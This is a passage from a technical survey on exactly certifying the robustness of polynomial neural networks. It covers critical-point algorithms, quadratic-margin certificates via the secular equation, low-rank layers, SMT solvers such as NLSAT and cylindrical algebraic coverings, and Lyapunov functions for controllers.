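In exact arithmetic, the method finds every isolated solution with probability one, and Alexandr and colleagues use it in what they call an exact certification algorithm. The guarantee weakens in floating-point arithmetic, where a program may jump between nearby paths or incorrectly classify a solution with a tiny imaginary part as real or non-real. A missed critical point can make the computed radius larger than the true one, in which case the verifier is unsound.

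*Computing points in connected components defined by a real inequation* (Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din, 2026) gives an example in which the numerical package HypersurfaceRegions misses a region. The package is meant to find a point in every region where a polynomial is not zero. The polynomial in the example is the product of two circle equations, and the circles overlap in a lens about 1/128 high and 1/65,536 wide. The package reported success but did not find a point in the lens. If such a polynomial were a margin, the predicted class would change on entering the lens.

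### Singular boundaries, unbounded pieces and several inequalities

The argument for the critical-point method assumed a smooth boundary. At a singular point, where the gradient of B is zero, the equation x − u = λ∇B(x) fails for every input u ≠ x. For example, if B = x₁² and the input is (1, 0), the boundary is the line x₁ = 0, at distance 1. But the equations x₁ − 1 = 2λx₁ and x₁² = 0 have no common solution, so a program that relied on them would report that the boundary is empty. The method also fails for the sum-of-squares margins in the previous section, because all their zeros are singular.

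A small change to the polynomial repairs this. The equation x₁² = ε, with ε > 0, describes two smooth lines, whose critical points are (√ε, 0) and (−√ε, 0). As ε tends to 0, both tend to (0, 0), the nearest point of the original line. An exact program keeps ε as a symbol, because no fixed number is small enough for all problems. It treats ε as an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive rational number, and takes the limit at the end. Basu describes a general deformation of this kind that turns any bounded set defined by a polynomial equation into a smooth one. The limits of the new critical points still include a point on every piece of the original set.

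With infinitesimals, one can also use linear functions on unbounded sets. One adds a variable xₙ₊₁ and intersects the set with the sphere x₁² + … + xₙ₊₁² = 1/ε², which has an infinitely large radius. This makes the set bounded, so every linear function has critical points on each piece of the intersection.

A region defined by several inequalities requires solving more systems. For example, suppose we minimise B itself for the small classifier over the square of half-width 1/10 around (0, 1). The minimum may lie in the interior, on one of the four edges or at one of the four corners. B's only stationary point in the plane is (−0.4, 0.2), which is outside the square, and its stationary point along the line through each edge is also outside the square. The minimum is therefore at a corner, and it is the −0.23 from the first section. A box in n dimensions has 3ⁿ such parts, including its interior,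 or 59,049 for ten inputs, while a ball has only its interior and its surface.

In general, one can move a point of a region defined by s polynomials within the region until some of the polynomials are zero, then look for critical points on the set where those polynomials vanish. Generically, at most n polynomials in n variables vanish at a common point, so only subsets of up to n polynomials matter. Basu's bound is a sum over these subsets, with a factor of 4 for each polynomial in the subset because the algorithm uses four slightly shifted copies of each.

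Strict inequalities such as B > 0 exclude points on the boundary. To find solutions, Berthomieu and colleagues draw a line in a fixed direction through each critical point, isolate the roots of the polynomial along it, and step both ways from the critical point by less than the distance to the next root. This gives one point in the region on each side of the boundary. An earlier technique excludes the boundary by adding a variable y and the equation y·B = 1, which raises both the number of variables and the degree by one.

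### Singly exponential bounds

Dima Grigoriev and Nicolai Vorobjov published the first algorithm of this kind in 1988. For s polynomials of degree d in n variables, its running time is about (sd) raised to a constant times n². James Renegar reduced the exponent to a constant times n in 1992. Ignoring the constants, this lowers the exponent from 100 to 10 for ten variables. Saugata Basu, Richard Pollack and Marie-Françoise Roy then bounded the effect of the number of polynomials separately from that of their degree, which gave the bound s^(n+1)·d^(O(n)) from the previous section.

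If some of the polynomials are equations, the exponent of s depends only on the dimension k′ of the set they define. Basu states the bound as s^(k′+1)·d^(O(n)). In layered form, the network with ten inputs and thirty hidden units has 40 variables, but its layer equations define a set of dimension 10, so the exponent of s is 11 instead of 41. The exponent of d still grows with the total number of variables.

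No algorithm that returns a point in every region can do much better than singly exponential time, because the number of regions can be exponential. If each of the s polynomials is a product of d generic linear polynomials, their zeros cut the space into at least (Csd)ⁿ regions, for some constant C. The hardness results of the previous section apply to robustness questions, but this argument doesn't apply directly, because answering a robustness question requires only the nearest boundary point.

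### What the programs solve

Current programs do not use the algorithms with the best proven bounds. Basu, Pollack and Roy's algorithm is deterministic and accepts singular and unbounded sets, but it computes with infinitesimals throughout, so every coefficient becomes a polynomial in them. Berthomieu and colleagues judge the constant in its exponent too large for a practical implementation. Current programs change the coordinates at random, so the bad cases almost never occur, and many assume that the surface is smooth. RAGlib, a Maple library by Mohab Safey El Din, provides algorithms of this type.

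The algorithm of Berthomieu and colleagues makes random choices that affect soundness. It either reports failure or returns a list of points, and the user sets the probability ε that it does not return a complete list. The bound on the running time contains a factor log(1/ε), so choosing a very small ε adds little to the bound. However, a certificate from such a program is probabilistic unless the list is separately checked for completeness.

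They implemented their algorithm in SageMath on top of msolve and compared it with other programs on random polynomials of degree 4 with all monomials present. The task was to find a point in every region where the polynomial is not zero. All programs ran on a single thread, with 1,500 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 25 days. The algorithm uses linear functions instead of the distance, and its largest system then has 4·3ⁿ⁻¹ solutions, about two thirds of the generic ED degree. The times are in seconds:

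| Variables | Solutions of the largest system | CAD (Maple) | Earlier critical-point algorithm | New algorithm | HypersurfaceRegions (numerical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 11,000 | 14 | 3 | 84 |
| 5 | 324 | over 25 days | 500 | 10 | 110 |
| 6 | 972 | over 25 days | 37,000 | 120 | 230 |
| 7 | 2,916 | over 25 days | over 25 days | 8,800 | 1,100 |
| 8 | 8,748 | over 25 days | over 25 days | 1,800,000 | 7,400 |
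| 9 | 26,244 | over 25 days | over 25 days | over 25 days | 38,000 |
| 10 | 78,732 | over 25 days | over 25 days | over 25 days | 170,000 |

With four variables, CAD returned 20,607 points and the new algorithm returned 13. The eight-variable run took about 21 days. With nine variables, msolve solved the system modulo some primes, but too few to recover the rational coefficients. Since the computations for different primes are independent, more processors should help. The numerical solver solved the ten-variable system in two days, but it does not guarantee that its list of solutions is complete.

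An SMT solver in Maple finished most of these problems in about a second, but it only had to find one point where the polynomial is positive, which is easy for a random polynomial. Its times are therefore little evidence of how quickly it could prove that no such point exists, which is harder.

The measured times also grow faster than the theory predicts. The proven bound for computing the representations is roughly cubic in the number of solutions, which triples with each added variable, so each variable should multiply the time by about 27. The time grew by a factor of 73 from six to seven variables and 205 from seven to eight. The program solves the systems with msolve's Gröbner bases, while the proof assumes a different method, and this step took most of the running time.

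Sparse polynomials allow many more variables. Berthomieu and colleagues also tested polynomials of degree 12 in which only k variables appear in terms of degree above 2. With k = 2, the new algorithm took 110 seconds for 20 variables and 960 seconds for 50, while the numerical solver took 3,300 and 200,000 seconds. The largest system for k = 3 had 2,662 solutions. With k = 4 and eight variables, the system had 29,282 solutions and the algorithm did not finish. So the difficulty depended mainly on k. A network has this structure if only k inputs pass through its deeper layers and the others reach the output through a single squaring layer.

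For purely quadratic polynomials, CAD was the fastest method and needed one second for 100 variables, against 1,200 for the new algorithm.

The largest systems that the new algorithm solved in the tests had about 10,000 solutions. If we take this as the limit for a distance computation, the generic count allows 11 inputs for margins of degree 3, seven for degree 4, four for degree 8 and three for degree 16. For degree 2, the count sets no practical limit. These numbers are probably optimistic for trained networks, because the test polynomials had only six-bit coefficients and longer coefficients require more primes.

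## Many inputs but quadratic outputs or a narrow first layer

A generic margin polynomial of degree 2 in n inputs has only 2n critical points, so a classifier with one hidden layer of squaring or bilinear units avoids the exponential growth in critical points that limits higher degrees. Certifying it over a ball requires solving one equation in one unknown, even for an image with hundreds of pixels. Deeper networks can also be reduced to a few variables if their first layer is narrow or if their later layers depend on the input only through a few quadratic polynomials.

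### The boundary of a quadratic margin

Write the margin as B(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c with a symmetric matrix A. A symmetric matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors. In coordinates along them, the quadratic part has no mixed terms and becomes α₁x₁² + … + αₙxₙ², where the αᵢ are the eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue is zero, B has exactly one stationary point. With the origin placed there,

B = e + α₁x₁² + … + αₙxₙ²,

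where e is the value of B at that point. Rotating and shifting the coordinates doesn't change any distance. The critical-point equation x − u = λ∇B(x) now splits into n separate equations, with solutions xᵢ = uᵢ/(1 − 2λαᵢ). Substituting them into B = 0 gives

e + α₁u₁²/(1 − 2λα₁)² + … + αₙuₙ²/(1 − 2λαₙ)² = 0.

Only λ is unknown, and clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial in λ of degree at most 2n. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so there are at most 1,568 critical points. The eigenvalues are usually irrational, but if the weights and the input are rational, so are the polynomial's coefficients, and a program can compute them from A by exact linear algebra.

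For the small classifier, the stationary point is (−0.4, 0.2), e is 1, and the eigenvalues are about −8.09 and 3.09. At the input (0, 1) the equation is

1 − 1.789/(1 + 16.18λ)² + 1.789/(1 − 6.18λ)² = 0,

and its root λ = −0.01034 gives the robustness radius of 0.105 found earlier.

The equation also shows when the ED degree is lower than 2n. Equal eigenvalues share a denominator and zero eigenvalues drop out, so the degree is 2r, where r is the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues. If e = 0, the leading term disappears and the degree is 2r − 2. If B has a slope along a direction with eigenvalue zero, as a linear skip connection can produce, the equation gains a term in λ without a denominator and its degree is 2r + 1. Alexandr and colleagues proved that there are no other cases. In the plane, the degree is 4 for ellipses and hyperbolas, 3 for parabolas, and 2 for circles and pairs of crossing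 lines.

The same paper proposes a training penalty that pushes the boundary towards a case with a lower ED degree. On the XOR problem, where the two classes occupy opposite quadrants, a penalty with weight 0.1 moved the boundary close to a pair of crossing lines, whose ED degree is 2 instead of 4. This saves little computation for quadratic margins, because 2n solutions are already few.

A classifier with k classes requires one such computation for each of the k − 1 rival classes, as in the previous section. With ten classes, this means nine equations of degree at most 1,568.

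### A certificate for a fixed radius

To certify a radius r, it is enough to show that the minimum of B over the ball is positive. Minimising a quadratic function over a ball is the trust-region subproblem, which *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) describes as well solved in theory and practice.

Let y = x − u, and let g be the gradient of B at u, with components gᵢ along the eigenvectors. If A has a negative eigenvalue, the minimum lies on the sphere |y| = r, because from any interior point one can move along the corresponding eigenvector and lower B. On the sphere, the stationary points satisfy yᵢ = −gᵢ/(2(αᵢ + μ)) for some multiplier μ, and the condition |y| = r becomes

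g₁²/(4(α₁ + μ)²) + … + gₙ²/(4(αₙ + μ)²) = r².

This is called the secular equation. It describes the same curve of points as the equation for λ, with μ = −1/(2λ), but selects the points at distance r instead of those where B is zero. The left side has a pole at each −αᵢ. As *Trust-region and $p$-regularized subproblems* (2021) shows, it is strictly convex between neighbouring poles, so each such interval contains at most two roots. There is one more root below all the poles and one above, so there are again at most 2n in total.

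The minimum corresponds to the largest root. By the criterion in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization* (2020), a stationary point is a global minimum exactly when μ is at least zero and at least −α, where α is the smallest eigenvalue. The "if" part has a short proof. Consider

F(y) = B(u + y) + μ(|y|² − r²).

Inside the ball the added term is zero or negative, so F ≤ B there. The condition on μ makes F convex, so the stationary point minimizes F. Since F and B agree on the sphere, this point also minimizes B on the ball.

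The proof also shows that a single number can certify the ball. If F is positive everywhere for some μ ≥ 0, then B is positive on the ball. For the small classifier at (0, 1) with r = 0.1, μ = 50 gives

F = 42y₁² − 2y₁y₂ + 53y₂² − 8y₁ + 4y₂ + 1/2.

The minimum of F is 9/178, so B is at least 9/178, about 0.051, on the whole disc. This replaces the 45 cells of the decomposition.

Whenever B is positive on the closed ball, some rational μ works, so the check needs only rational arithmetic. A program can find a candidate in floating point, round it to a rational, and test F exactly by Gaussian elimination, so rounding errors in the search cannot produce a false certificate. The candidate is the root of the secular function to the right of all its poles. The function is strictly decreasing there, so bisection finds the root. *An active-set algorithm for norm constrained quadratic problems* (2019)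 instead computes it as the rightmost eigenvalue of a single matrix.

### Several quadratic conditions at once

Some questions cannot be decided one margin at a time. For example, a ball contains an input that the network assigns to one particular class out of ten only if a single point satisfies nine inequalities and the ball constraint. Checking the inequalities separately is not enough, because "there exists" does not distribute over "and".

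One can still add a multiplier for each constraint and test whether the sum is positive everywhere. This remains sound but is no longer complete. The triangle graph from the section on hardness gives an example. There the margin was 5/2 minus a sum over the three edges, and its minimum on the box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 was 1/2. Lowering the constant to 11/5 gives

B = 0.7 + (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/2,

whose minimum on the box is 0.2. The box is the set where xᵢ² ≤ 1 for each i. By symmetry, unequal multipliers are no better than equal ones, so we can add μ(xᵢ² − 1) for each i with the same μ. The result is bounded below only if μ ≥ 1/4, and at the origin its value is then at most 0.7 − 3/4 = −0.05. The classifier is robust, but no choice of multipliers proves it.

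Alexander Barvinok's 1993 algorithm, in *Feasibility testing for systems of real quadratic equations*, decides exactly whether k equations xᵀMᵢx = 0 in n variables have a common solution other than x = 0. For fixed k, the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in n. To put quadratic inequalities in this form, one multiplies the linear terms by a new variable v and the constants by v², then adds the square of a separate new variable to each inequality to turn "≤ 0" into "= 0". The ball constraint, for example, becomes |y|² − r²v² + s² = 0. If v were zero, this equation would force y and s to be zero, and then every other new variable would be zero too. Every nonzero solution therefore has v ≠ 0, and dividing by v gives a point that satisfies the original inequalities. The ten-class question with 784 inputs becomes ten equations in 795 variables.

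In 2005, Grigoriev and Pasechnik, in *Polynomial-time computing over quadratic maps I*, extended this to sets of the form

p(Q₁(x), …, Q_k(x)) = 0,

where the Qⱼ are polynomials of degree at most 2 and p is any polynomial of degree d in k variables. Some deep networks have margins of this form. If the first hidden layer squares its inputs and the second has k units, each of those k units receives a quadratic polynomial in x, and the later layers compute p. The first layer can have any width.

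Their algorithm computes a point on every connected piece of the set. It looks for critical points of the coordinate x₁, where all components but the first of

p₁∇Q₁(x) + … + p_k∇Q_k(x)

are zero. Here pⱼ is the derivative of p with respect to its j-th variable, evaluated at the values y₁ = Q₁(x), …, y_k = Q_k(x). Each gradient ∇Qⱼ is linear in x. If one treats y₁, …, y_k as additional unknowns, the equations become linear in x, and linear algebra expresses most coordinates of x as fractions of polynomials in the rest. A deformation with infinitesimals ensures that at most k coordinates of x remain. This leaves at most 2k variables, and the number of inputs affects only the degree of the polynomials, which is proportional to nd. Solving the remaining system takes (dn)^(O(k)) operations.

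Within the same bound, the algorithm can minimise a polynomial in the Qⱼ over the set. The squared distance to an input is quadratic, so it can be included among the Qⱼ and minimised to find the robustness radius. The algorithm represents solutions exactly, as roots of polynomials in one variable.

The exponent must grow with k, because the n equations xᵢ² = 1 have 2ⁿ solutions. According to Grigoriev and Pasechnik, Barvinok's algorithm takes n^(O(k²)) operations. If we set the hidden constants to 1 and ignore d, the ten-class question takes about 10²⁸⁹ operations by Barvinok's bound and 10²⁹ by the later bound. Since 2⁷⁸⁴ is about 10²³⁶, Barvinok's bound is worse here than one exponential in the number of inputs. With two quadratics, the same crude count gives about 400 billion and 600,000 operations, respectively. These results are evidence that two or three quadratic conditions are tractable,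 but they don't make ten practical.

Bienstock proved a version of the result with a tolerance ε, for minimising a quadratic function under a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which confines the region to a ball or other ellipsoid. The running time is polynomial in the length of the data and in log(1/ε). The algorithm returns a lower bound on the minimum, so a positive bound proves the property despite the tolerance. But a point that appears to violate the property may lie slightly outside the region, in which case it is not a counterexample.

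Neither result helps with a box, which has n constraints and makes the problem NP-hard, as in the graph example. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) shows that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if only a fixed number of linear constraints are added to a ball. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (2019) cites a 1991 proof by Pardalos and Vavasis that quadratic programming (minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints) is NP-hard even when the matrix has only one negative eigenvalue.

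### A first layer with few units

If the first hidden layer has h units, fewer than the n inputs, the network's output depends on the input x only through the h numbers z = Wx, where W is that layer's weight matrix. Moving the input in a direction perpendicular to all rows of W does not change the output. One can therefore rotate the coordinates so that the first h span the rows of W, and then drop the remaining coordinates. The decision boundary is a cylinder over a surface in h dimensions. This holds for any activation and any depth.

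A ball of radius r around u projects to a ball of radius r in the h remaining coordinates, so a robustness question about 784 inputs becomes the same question about h inputs. The rotation usually contains square roots, so a program that needs rational numbers can use the change δ in z as its variable instead. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the ball becomes the ellipsoid δᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δ ≤ r².

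For example, let a network with three inputs have the hidden values

z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃.

The two rows are perpendicular and have length 3, so a ball of radius r becomes a disc of radius 3r. The box in which each input varies by at most ε becomes a hexagon.

The projection of a box is a polytope called a zonotope. A generic one has 2·C(n, h − 1) faces of the highest dimension, where C(n, h − 1) is the number of ways to choose h − 1 of the n inputs. With 784 inputs, this is 1,568 faces for h = 2, 613,872 for h = 3 and about 160 million for h = 4. By contrast, the projected ball needs one inequality for any h. For fixed h, the number of faces is polynomial in n, and the 2019 paper on box constraints cites an algorithm that constructs such zonotopes in parallel to solve quadratic problems of fixed rank. Enclosing the box in a ball is sound and simpler, but the ball's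 radius is ε√n, or 28ε for 784 inputs, so this can reject many robust classifiers.

For networks with one hidden layer and activation tᵈ, Alexandr and colleagues proved that the ED degree depends only on the smaller of n and h. A cubic network with three inputs and two classes has ED degree 21 with three hidden units and 9 with two. Their computations showed the same effect for attention without the softmax. With a single token, rank-1 weights and one output coordinate, they found 12 critical points whether the token had four coordinates or ten, while a generic cubic in ten inputs has 3,069.

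In a deeper network, the limits estimated in the previous section, such as seven inputs for a margin of degree 4, apply to h instead of n, however many pixels the image has. Narrow later layers can reduce the number of solutions further.

### Weights that are only nearly low-rank

Trained weight matrices rarely have exact low rank, but many of their singular values may be small. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Suppose we keep the h largest and collect the rest in a matrix E, whose largest singular value is σ. Expanding the margin around the input gives

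B(u + y) = B(u) + gᵀy + yᵀ(A − E)y + yᵀEy,

and the last term is at most σr² in absolute value on the ball. The other terms depend on h + 1 coordinates of y, namely those along the h kept eigenvectors and one along the rest of the gradient. If their minimum over the ball is greater than σr², the classifier is robust.

Suppose a margin with 784 inputs has the eigenvalues −4 and 3, and all others are at most 0.05 in absolute value. At the input, let B be 1 and let the gradient have component 1 along each of the two main eigenvectors and along one further direction. The kept part is

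−4y₁² + 3y₂² + y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + 1.

Take r = 0.28, so that r² = 0.0784 and the ball contains the box in which each pixel varies by at most 0.01. The discarded part is at most 0.05 · 0.0784, or about 0.004. Adding 6(|y|² − 0.0784) to the kept part gives

2y₁² + 9y₂² + 6y₃² + y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + 0.5296,

whose minimum is about 0.335. The margin is therefore at least 0.331 on the ball and on the box.

At r = 0.37, the minimum of the kept part is about 0.0061 and the bound on the discarded part is 0.0068, so the test is inconclusive. Keeping more eigenvectors resolves this, and keeping all 784 makes the test exact.

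The expansion around the input matters because dropping E from the network itself gives an error of xᵀEx, which can reach σ(|u| + r)². For an input of length 5 in the example, this bound is about 1.39, which is more than the margin.

For one quadratic margin over a ball, truncation saves little computation, because the secular equation handles all 784 eigenvalues directly. Truncation helps more with several margins at once, with boxes, and with deeper networks. In a deeper network with a nearly low-rank first layer, dropping the small singular values changes the hidden values z by at most σr. The verifier must multiply this by a bound on how quickly the rest of the network's output can change with z, which may be large.

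### Spectra of trained bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues measured how quickly the eigenvalues fall off in trained networks. Their MNIST handwritten-digit classifier has one bilinear layer and no biases, and the matrix for each digit has 512 eigenvalues. Only a small fraction are clearly nonzero, and keeping only a handful per digit lowered the accuracy by about 0.01%. After this truncation, the margin between two digits depends on the kept eigenvectors of both. Even without truncation, the margin is a quadratic form with at most 512 distinct nonzero eigenvalues and e = 0, so the ED degree of its boundary is at most 1,022.

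Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowers the rank by reducing the number of important eigenvalues. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of adding noise to the inputs. According to the main text, more noise lowers the rank, but measurements of the effective number of eigenvalues in an appendix show that noise raises it. The appendix gives the more direct evidence.

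Their evidence for language models is indirect. They trained transformers of 6, 12 and 16 layers with bilinear layers and used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many features, each rarely active. On inputs where a feature was active, an approximation with a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's value, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. These correlations depend strongly on how long the autoencoder trains. In one experiment, 16 times as much training raised the average from 0.17 to 0.59.

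None of these measurements bounds σ. A correlation or an accuracy describes typical inputs, but a certificate must cover every input in the ball, including directions that the data hardly use. For example, in a digit classifier trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues built a perturbation from an eigenvector and restricted it to pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. It caused more errors than random perturbations did. They suggest that one could prove bounds on a layer's outputs from the weights that a low-rank description leaves out. The term σr² gives such a bound for a single layer.

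Later work makes it less likely that a few directions suffice in a large model. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) argues that low-rank constraints are often too restrictive, because neural representations typically span all dimensions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that higher-rank structures are common in language-model activations. Both papers study activations rather than the eigenvalues of a network's weights, so they don't contradict the measurements on digits.

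Designers may also move away from purely bilinear layers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a replacement that matches SwiGLU in performance and data efficiency while keeping the weights' useful structure. But a signed square is not a polynomial, so a network with this activation has no margin polynomial, and the methods of this section don't apply to it directly.

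## Controllers with a few state variables: SMT solvers

A network that controls a machine often has few inputs because the machine has few state variables. A cruise controller may need only the distance to the car ahead and the speed at which the gap closes. Exact methods apply to such a network without the reductions of the previous section. But the safety conditions usually contain many polynomial constraints joined by "and" and "or", and SMT solvers are designed for such formulas.

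A traditional SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, with a theory solver. The SAT solver picks a set of constraints that would make the formula true, and the theory solver decides whether real numbers can satisfy all of them together. If not, the theory solver returns a contradictory subset, and the SAT solver avoids that combination from then on. For a ten-class classifier, "some rival class scores at least as high" is an "or" of nine inequalities, and the solver can examine one rival at a time.

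For polynomial constraints, the theory solver needs only one solution or a proof that there is none, so it doesn't have to compute a full CAD. SMT-RAT, a solver with an incremental version of CAD, computes one projection polynomial at a time and checks the new sample points before it continues. If a few of the constraints contradict each other, it can stop before it reaches the rest. Two newer methods never construct a full decomposition.

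### One excluded interval per conflict

Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura published the first of them, NLSAT, in 2012. It assigns numbers to the variables one at a time. When it cannot extend an assignment, it uses CAD projections to find similar assignments that must also fail. For the small classifier and the disc of radius 1/10 around (0, 1), the constraints are B ≤ 0 (the input is not in the first class) and C ≤ 0 (the input is in the disc).

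Suppose the solver first tries x₁ = 0. Then B is 3x₂² − 2x₂, so B ≤ 0 requires x₂ to be between 0 and 2/3, while C ≤ 0 requires it to be between 0.9 and 1.1. No x₂ satisfies both, so the solver has a conflict. The same argument works for other values of x₁ as long as the roots of B and C exist and keep their order. As shown in the section on two inputs, this can change only at a root of either discriminant or of the resultant. The nearest such roots on either side of 0 are −0.054 and 0.1, so no x₁ between them can be part of a solution.

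NLSAT records this as a new clause:

B > 0 ∨ C > 0 ∨ x₁ ≤ −0.054 ∨ x₁ ≥ 0.1.

It stores the first endpoint exactly, as the larger root of 25x₁² + 20x₁ + 1. The clause is true for all real numbers, so it stays valid for the rest of the search. Whenever both constraints hold, it keeps x₁ out of the excluded interval. Five more attempts exclude the rest of the line:

| Value tried for x₁ | Constraints in the conflict | Values of x₁ excluded |
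|---|---|---|
| 0 | B ≤ 0 and C ≤ 0 | −0.054 to 0.1 |
| −0.08 | B ≤ 0 | −0.746 to −0.054 |
| −1 | C ≤ 0 | below −0.1 |
| 1 | C ≤ 0 | above 0.1 |
| 0.1 | B ≤ 0 and C ≤ 0 | 0.1 |
| (−2 + √3)/5 | B ≤ 0 and C ≤ 0 | (−2 + √3)/5 |

The last two rows are the endpoints that the open intervals leave out. The six attempts prove that the classifier is robust on the disc. The full decomposition needed nine cells on the line and 45 in the plane to prove the same thing.

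For radius 0.11, where the classifier is not robust, the search is shorter. The attempt x₁ = 0 again fails and excludes the interval from −0.054 to 0.087, where the decision boundary first crosses the circle. If the solver tries x₁ = 0.1 next, x₂ = 0.96 satisfies both constraints, which gives the misclassified point (0.1, 0.96) found earlier. The full decomposition for this radius had 77 cells.

### Covering the line

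*Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that excludes regions similarly but organises the search differently. Above a partial assignment such as x₁ = 0, each constraint excludes some intervals of the next variable. Here C ≤ 0 excludes everything below 0.9, and B ≤ 0 excludes everything above 2/3. These intervals overlap and cover the whole line. From this covering the algorithm derives an interval around x₁ = 0 on which the same covering works, then repeats the procedure one variable lower. If the excluded intervals of the first variable cover its whole line, the constraints have no solution. The result is a cylindrical algebraic covering, whose cells may overlap, whereas those of a CAD must be disjoint. Individual constraints may also change sign within a cell, because the only requirement is that the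 cell contains no solution.

On the small classifier, a covering algorithm can make the same six attempts as NLSAT. It is a separate theory solver that can work with any SAT solver, whereas NLSAT merges the search for numbers with the search for true/false values. Ábrahám and colleagues also compare their method with Christopher Brown's non-uniform CAD, which splits space into disjoint cells without arranging them in cylinders, and argue that coverings learn more from each conflict.

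Usually several coverings are possible, and the choice affects how much the solver can exclude. At x₁ = −0.08, B is positive for every x₂, so the constraint B ≤ 0 alone covers the line. A solver could also use C ≤ 0 for the part below x₂ = 0.94 and B ≤ 0 for the rest, but the excluded interval would then end at −0.1, where the circle's roots disappear, instead of −0.746. *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) treats the choice of covering as a set covering problem, the task of finding the best collection of sets that together contain everything.

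When a clause has several unevaluated inequalities, NLSAT first picks one to satisfy and then looks for a number that satisfies it. *Improving NLSAT for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic* (2024) modifies the solver Z3 to use the set of values allowed by the whole clause instead. For the "or" over nine rival classes, this is the union of nine sets, so the solver does not have to pick one rival first. *DNLSAT* (2024) changes the variable order during the search, whereas CAD has to fix it in advance.

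### Why the worst case stays doubly exponential

The endpoints of the excluded intervals are still roots of discriminants and resultants. When a conflict in the last variable rules out an interval of the previous variable, the endpoints come from one projection. Combining such intervals into a conflict one variable lower requires projecting the projections, so the degrees can grow as they do in a full CAD. For a margin of degree 4 in four variables, the discriminants alone can have degree 12, then 132, then 17,292. The proof that every CAD of certain polynomials is enormous does not apply to coverings, because it assumes that every polynomial has constant sign on each cell. But nobody has shown that coverings avoid the growth in general.

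Typical running times fall because a conflict seldom involves all the constraints. With 20 constraints, a full projection computes 20 discriminants and 190 resultants. If three constraints cover the line at some sample point, the solver needs three discriminants and only a few resultants there. For a robustness question, every sample point outside the ball conflicts with the ball constraint alone, so the solver needs only that constraint's projections, which never exceed degree 2.

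A robustness question for two classes, however, has only two constraints, and a conflict inside the ball usually involves both, so the solver must compute the discriminant of the margin polynomial. Conflict-driven search should therefore help most when the formula has many low-degree constraints, as safety conditions for controllers often do, and least when it has a single dense margin from a deep network.

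### Solver competitions

The annual competition SMT-COMP runs solvers on problems from SMT-LIB, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per problem. SMT-COMP's *qf nra model validation* (2025) lists 2,777 problems in nonlinear real arithmetic from the 2025 competition, for which a solver had to return satisfying values that a checker could confirm. For a network, this task corresponds to finding an input that violates the property. SMT-RAT won with 2,090 correct answers in about 23,000 seconds of processor time, and cvc5 gave 2,017 in about 10,900 seconds.

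Certifying a network needs the opposite answer, "unsatisfiable". The 2024 results in SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) include both kinds of problem, 3,104 in all:

| Solver | Solved | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-alpha | 2,813 | 1,418 | 1,395 | 271 |
| cvc5 | 2,788 | 1,360 | 1,428 | 316 |

Yices2 came third, solving 2,693 problems, but won the ranking for answers within 24 seconds. Z3-alpha is a variant of Z3. Z3 and Yices2 use NLSAT-type methods. cvc5, which uses coverings, proved the most problems unsatisfiable. A difference of 33 problems is weak evidence that coverings are better for proving unsatisfiability, since the programs differ in many other ways.

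The competition also has a smaller category that adds uninterpreted functions, whose only constraint is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Such a function could represent an unknown component of a controlled system. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFNRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), Yices2 solved 47 of 48 problems, cvc5 solved 37 and SMTInterpol solved 3.

A general solver now settles about nine in ten of the competition's problems, but these scores are weak evidence about margin polynomials, which are usually denser than SMT-LIB's problems. Solvers that first shrink the region with approximations may do better. Fatnassi and Shoukry (2022) report a hundredfold speed-up for *PolyARBerNN* over Z3 8.9 and Yices 2.6.

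### Lyapunov functions

Robustness concerns a single evaluation of a network, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Simulating the system from every possible state would never end. A Lyapunov function replaces this with conditions on individual states. It is a function V of the state that is zero at a chosen resting point and, everywhere else in a region around it, is positive and decreases along trajectories. Trajectories that start close enough to the resting point then converge to it.

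For example, let x₁ be the position and x₂ the velocity of an object, and let the controller set the acceleration to

u = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁².

Three squaring units can compute this. They hold x₁, x₁ + x₂ + 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 before squaring, and the output weights are 1, −1/4 and 1/4. If V is also a polynomial network, its rate of change along a trajectory is

(∂V/∂x₁)·x₂ + (∂V/∂x₂)·u,

which is a polynomial in x₁ and x₂. To check V on the disc of radius 1/2 around the origin, a solver therefore decides whether a sentence with a single quantifier block is true:

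∃x₁ ∃x₂ [ 0 < x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1/4 ∧ (V ≤ 0 ∨ rate ≥ 0) ].

Let the first candidate be V = x₁² + x₂². Its rate of change is 2x₂(x₁² − x₂), which is positive if x₂ lies between 0 and x₁². The solver might return (0.4, 0.1), where the rate is 0.012. Adding this state to the training data pushes the network towards a V that decreases there. One such function is

V = (x₁ + x₂)² + 2x₁² + x₂²,

again the output of three squaring units. Its rate is −2x₁² − 2x₂² + 2x₁³ + 4x₁²x₂. In the disc, |x₁| ≤ 1/2, so 2x₁³ is at most x₁² and 4x₁²x₂ is at most x₁² + x₂². The rate is therefore at most −x₂². If x₂ = 0, the rate is −2x₁²(1 − x₁), which is negative unless x₁ is also zero. The solver finds no counterexample, and the proof is complete.

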